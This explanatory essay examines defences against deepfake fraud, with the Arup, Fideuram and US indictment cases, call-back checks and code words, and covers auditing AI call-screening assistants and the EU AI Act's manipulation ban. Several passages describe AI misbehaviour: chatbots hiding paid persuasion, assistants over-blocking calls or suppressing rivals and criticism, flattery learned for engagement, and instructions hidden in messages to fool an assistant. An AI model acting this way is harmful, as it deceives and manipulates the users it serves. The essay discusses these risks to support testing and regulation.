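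Past records help in the same way. A newspaper may have its photographer's original files, and a bank may know how a customer usually pays. A company that runs a chatbot could store its answers and search them when somebody asks whether it wrote a passage. Chakraborty and colleagues cite research in which this worked with a collection of 15 million stored texts. However, the company has to keep people's conversations, and the search can't identify text written by a rival's model.

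Defenders also often control the channel. A platform can limit how many messages a new account sends, and a court can ask for the phone that made a recording. Even an attacker with the newest generator has to follow these rules or find a way round them. Private messages and services run by careless or hostile companies offer much less protection.

Hiding an influence can weaken it. The bookshop chatbot lost more than half of its persuasive advantage when it had to conceal its aim, and the faintest changes to photographs barely affected people's guesses. This trade-off does not apply to fabrication, because a more realistic cloned voice is both harder to detect and more effective.

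## What protects people who cannot tell?

The best protection is usually a check that works as well against a perfect fake as against a clumsy one. A company that rings its finance chief on his usual number before sending money doesn't need to know whether the man on the video call was real. Such checks have stopped some large frauds, although the evidence is mostly individual cases. They do little for people who have no reason to check, such as shoppers steered by a chatbot, who depend on somebody else to check the chatbot for them.

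### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, a finance employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer. Kong reports in *'Everyone looked real'* that the sender wanted him to carry out a secret transaction. According to SC Media's *Deepfake video conference convinces employee to send $25M to scammers*, the employee suspected that the message was phishing, a fraudulent attempt to obtain money or passwords.

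He then joined a group video call, where he saw and heard people he recognised as the finance chief and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reports that he put his suspicions aside after the call. Everyone else on it was a fake that the fraudsters had made from publicly available footage.

Somebody asked the employee to introduce himself, but he didn't otherwise interact with the people on screen. In The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, he recalls that the "CFO" spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. The police concluded that the whole meeting was a recording, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a lawmaker. The fraudsters sent further instructions by instant message.

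Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), the South China Morning Post reports. The fraud came to light when he contacted head office directly.

The employee did check the suspicious message, in a sense, by attending the call, but the people who sent the message also controlled the call. The familiar faces may have seemed like separate witnesses, but they all came from the same fraudsters and so added no independent evidence.

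Calling head office on a number from the company's own directory before the first transfer would almost certainly have stopped the fraud. Even a call after the first transfer would have saved most of the money, since the transfers averaged about HK$13 million each.

The Hong Kong police also advise people to test a caller by asking them to turn their head or by talking with them. A recording could not have responded to either test. But a junior employee may not dare, in front of colleagues, to ask the finance chief to turn his head, and software can now animate a copied face live. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with free software, though he says in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that it wasn't very convincing. He also points out that the fraudsters never broke into Arup's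 computers, so stronger computer security alone would not have stopped them.

Publicity didn't stop them either. In May 2024, more than three months after the case made the news, a fake finance chief persuaded an employee of another multinational company in Hong Kong to send nearly HK$4 million after a video meeting of almost half an hour.

### Fake lawyers as confirmation

More recent frauds have given victims false confirmation. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) describes one that began in February 2026 at Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo. The account relies on two unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment.

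Fideuram's chairman at the time, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Callers then confirmed the request by phone, using a copy of the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm. Molesini told his finance department to arrange the transfers, and €95 million went abroad. Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities, which helped recover about €53 million.

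US prosecutors describe a similar method in an indictment unsealed in November 2026. They accuse three men of helping to steal about $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, the group sent employees a confidentiality agreement to sign. It then used a copy of the chief executive's voice, and sometimes face, to refer them to a lawyer at an international firm.

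The group generally used the names of real lawyers, so an employee who looked up a name would have found a real person at a real firm. The employee would have discovered the fraud only by contacting that person through the firm. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) reports that one of the accused allegedly kept a script with lines meant to stop employees from discussing the calls with colleagues. Fraudsters would probably use such lines only if they thought a colleague might spoil the plan. The charges are unproven, and lawyers for one of the men deny that he was involved.

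### Calling back and getting a second approval

Calling back works because a fraudster who controls an incoming call usually doesn't control the number the victim rings afterwards. It fails if the victim uses a number from the suspicious message, or if the fraudster has taken over the real person's phone account.

Fraud probably succeeds more often because nobody makes the call than because the call fails to expose it. Suppose employees call back to check about 90% of large payment requests, and a call exposes a fraud 99% of the time. About 11% of frauds will still succeed, nearly all because somebody skipped the call. Requiring a call for every large payment is therefore safer than leaving the decision to employees, who may not suspect anything.

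Checking payments costs little. A company that spends ten minutes checking each of its 2,000 large payments a year will use about 333 hours. At $100 an hour, the checks would be worthwhile even if they prevented a loss as large as Arup's only once in 700 years.

Approval by a second person helps if that person checks separately. If a fake fools 30% of employees and two of them judge it independently, it will fool both only 9% of the time. If the second only confirms that the first has signed, the figure stays at 30%. At Fideuram, other employees handled the transfers, but the order really did come from their chairman, so checking with him would not have exposed the fraud. They would have had to ask Intesa's chief executive.

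The US indictment includes a case where the safeguards worked better. In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment bank authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million after hearing from a fake chief executive and a fake lawyer. Ynetnews' *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* reports that the operations department stopped the payment at the last moment, which didn't require anyone there to recognise a cloned voice. In Khaleej Times' *Deepfake fraud* (2026), Santiago Pontiroli of the security company Acronis blames processes that allow "a single interaction to trigger action".

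These cases can't show what share of frauds each check stops. Companies have little reason to publicise failed attempts, and a department that stops one fraud may miss others.

### Code words, delays and independent sources

Family members or executives can check each other's identity with a code word agreed in advance or a question about shared experience. CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18% Globally In 2025* gives a second-hand account of fraudsters who copied the voice of Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, including his southern Italian accent. The call ended after an executive asked something that only Vigna would know.

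A stranger is unlikely to guess a well-chosen code word, but could find it in the family's messages or hear it during an earlier call. The real son could also forget it, especially in an emergency, and a fraudster can exploit this by claiming to be too upset to remember. The family should decide beforehand that, without the right word, the mother will hang up and call her son back. Otherwise, she has to judge the excuse from the same convincing voice.

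A delay on large payments gives the victim time to calm down and the bank time to notice something odd. Fideuram noticed the irregularities quickly, but the money had already left. If the bank had held the money until then, it might have saved all of it instead of a little over half. At Arup, a one-day hold might have changed nothing, because the employee believed the story for about a week. Delays also make honest customers wait, and fraudsters can avoid them by splitting a payment into smaller ones, unless the limit applies to the total sent to new accounts.

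Confirmation from another source helps only if the fraudster didn't arrange it. A useful test is whether the confirmation would have arrived even if the request were false. The lawyer's call to Molesini fails this test, but a call from Molesini to Intesa's head office would have passed.

Sometimes an outside source contacts the victim first. In Operation Level Up, the FBI has warned nearly 9,000 victims of cryptocurrency fraud, and FOX6's *Crypto scam networks targeting Americans dismantled in global sting, 270+ arrested* puts the losses prevented by April 2026 at an estimated $562 million, or about $62,000 per person. The operation wasn't specific to AI fraud, and the estimate depends on how much more people would have sent without the warning. Fraudsters can also pose as the FBI, so people who get such a warning should call the bureau on a published number.

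### AI assistants that decide what gets through

An AI assistant could do some of this checking automatically. When a caller sounds like the son, it could ring his usual number before putting the call through to his mother. It wouldn't panic, and it could check every call, which few people have the patience to do. Similar software could screen messages or check what a headset displays.

But an assistant that chooses what reaches its user can also hide things from her. Suppose the mother gets 1,000 calls a year, 20 of them fraudulent, and her assistant blocks 90% of the frauds and 2% of the genuine calls. It will stop 18 frauds and about 20 genuine calls. She may find out about the two frauds that got through, but she may not know about the genuine calls that were blocked. Customers complain mostly about mistakes they notice, so the company will have a reason to make the assistant block more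 calls.

The company may have other motives. It could set the assistant to hold back a competitor's offers or leave criticism of the company out of a news summary, and the user would see nothing wrong. Fraudsters might also try to fool the assistant, for instance by hiding instructions for it in a message. If millions of people use the same assistant, a fake that gets past one copy will probably get past most of them.

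A safer design would let the assistant warn its user and delay a call or message, but not delete anything. The assistant would put whatever it held back in a folder the user could open without its help. The operating system would also need an off switch that the assistant couldn't control. The user would still have to make some effort, and might never open the folder.

Somebody other than the company should therefore test the assistant. Testers could send it known frauds and genuine calls from ordinary-looking accounts, then count the frauds it lets through and the genuine calls it blocks. To show with 95% confidence that it blocks fewer than 1% of genuine calls, they would need to make about 300 such calls and have every one get through. They would have to repeat the test after major updates.

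An average error rate could still hide favouritism, so testers should also send pairs of messages that differ in only one respect, such as whether the sender is the assistant's maker or a competitor. Auditors found omissions by chatbots this way, by changing only the country in a request. Testers can do this without access to the company's software, though access would help explain any difference they found.

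### What the EU bans

Besides its marking duties, the European Union's AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

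Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists four conditions. The ban applies only if all of them hold:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

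Under the Act, material distortion means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise would not have. A cloned voice that persuades a mother to send her savings to a stranger would seem to meet all four conditions. The bookshop chatbot changed many people's choices, but buying a disappointing novel is hardly a significant harm.

The European Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act covered only subliminal techniques. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The change matters because a mother fooled by a cloned voice hears it clearly and is wrong only about who is speaking, so the technique is deceptive but not subliminal.

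The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give examples of each technique. A subliminal system might flash words or pictures in a video too quickly for viewers to notice. A manipulative one might use background sounds or images to make people anxious and so influence what they do. Freshfields cites the guidelines' example of a deceptive system, a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a friend or relative.

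Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the guidelines are not binding. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that, under the guidelines, the Act doesn't apply to research and development before a system reaches the market, except for real-world testing. This leaves room for laboratory experiments on manipulation.

### Enforcement so far

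The Commission's first publicised steps under the Act concerned other rules. On 29 August 2026, its AI Office formally requested information from providers of general-purpose AI models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests were about safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

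The Commission has also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to investigate X. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the investigation opened in January 2026, after sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok appeared on the platform.

The EU's AI Office and national authorities split responsibility for the manipulation ban. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) explains that the AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others. A national authority would therefore normally oversee a small shop that tells another company's model to push certain products, while the AI Office would oversee the model.

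In July 2026, researchers and campaign groups wrote to the European Commission, urging it to use its new powers over general-purpose models with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Those companies already have to address harmful manipulation as one of the large-scale risks of their models. But a regulator that looked only at them could miss a shop that misuses an ordinary model.

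### Victims who have nothing to report

The Commission has launched a complaints tool for alleged breaches of the Act, but people can't report manipulation they haven't noticed. People's suspicions may also be unreliable. In the bookshop experiment, people who used the ordinary search page reported bias almost as often as those whose chatbot hid its aim, so a regulator could hardly have told from complaints alone which of the two to investigate.

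The effect of hidden persuasion is much clearer from people's choices. The share who chose a sponsored book was 14 percentage points higher with hidden persuasion than with the neutral chatbot. A researcher who could randomly assign customers to the two versions would need about 180 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

No individual customer could prove the same thing. About two thirds of those who chose a sponsored book would presumably have chosen one with the neutral chatbot too, and nobody can tell which ones. The ban covers distorting the behaviour of groups as well as individuals, so evidence about a group might be enough.

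To gather this evidence, auditors or researchers need access to the system, including the ability to run such comparisons. They also need logs that record which instructions the chatbot had, what it told people and what those people then did. A company could leave incriminating records out of its logs, so auditors or researchers should compare them with conversations from their own test accounts. The logs will also contain private conversations, which researchers would have to protect.

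The Commission's whistleblower tool may be more useful here than the complaints tool, because an employee who wrote the instruction to hide the chatbot's aim knows about it even if every customer is satisfied.

### Too narrow or too vague?

The ban is narrow because it requires significant harm. If a chatbot costs a million people €5 each, they lose €5 million in total, but each person loses very little. Regulators might be able to count the group's combined loss, but a company could argue that small losses don't become significant just because there are many of them. Without a harm requirement, though, the ban could cover much ordinary advertising.

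The wording is also vague. The Act gives no figure for how much a technique must impair a decision, or how much harm is significant. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate. Yet the text includes the word "purposefully", and Freshfields reports that incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. If a chatbot learned to flatter people because flattered users stayed longer, its developer would have trouble knowing whether the ban applied.

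Lawmakers worded a newer ban more precisely. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers can break this rule if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of using a system that lacks adequate safeguards (William Fry, *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline*, 2026). An inspector can test whether an image generator's safeguards block such requests and does not need to find a victim first. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

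Manipulation is harder to define by its output, because the same sentence can be honest advice from one chatbot and part of a hidden sales plan from another. Lawmakers could still ban specific practices, such as instructing a chatbot to conceal that its recommendations are paid promotion. An inspector could find that instruction in a log without measuring anyone's behaviour. But a ban limited to listed practices would not cover new ones, much as the Commission's original proposal would not have covered a cloned voice that the victim could hear clearly.
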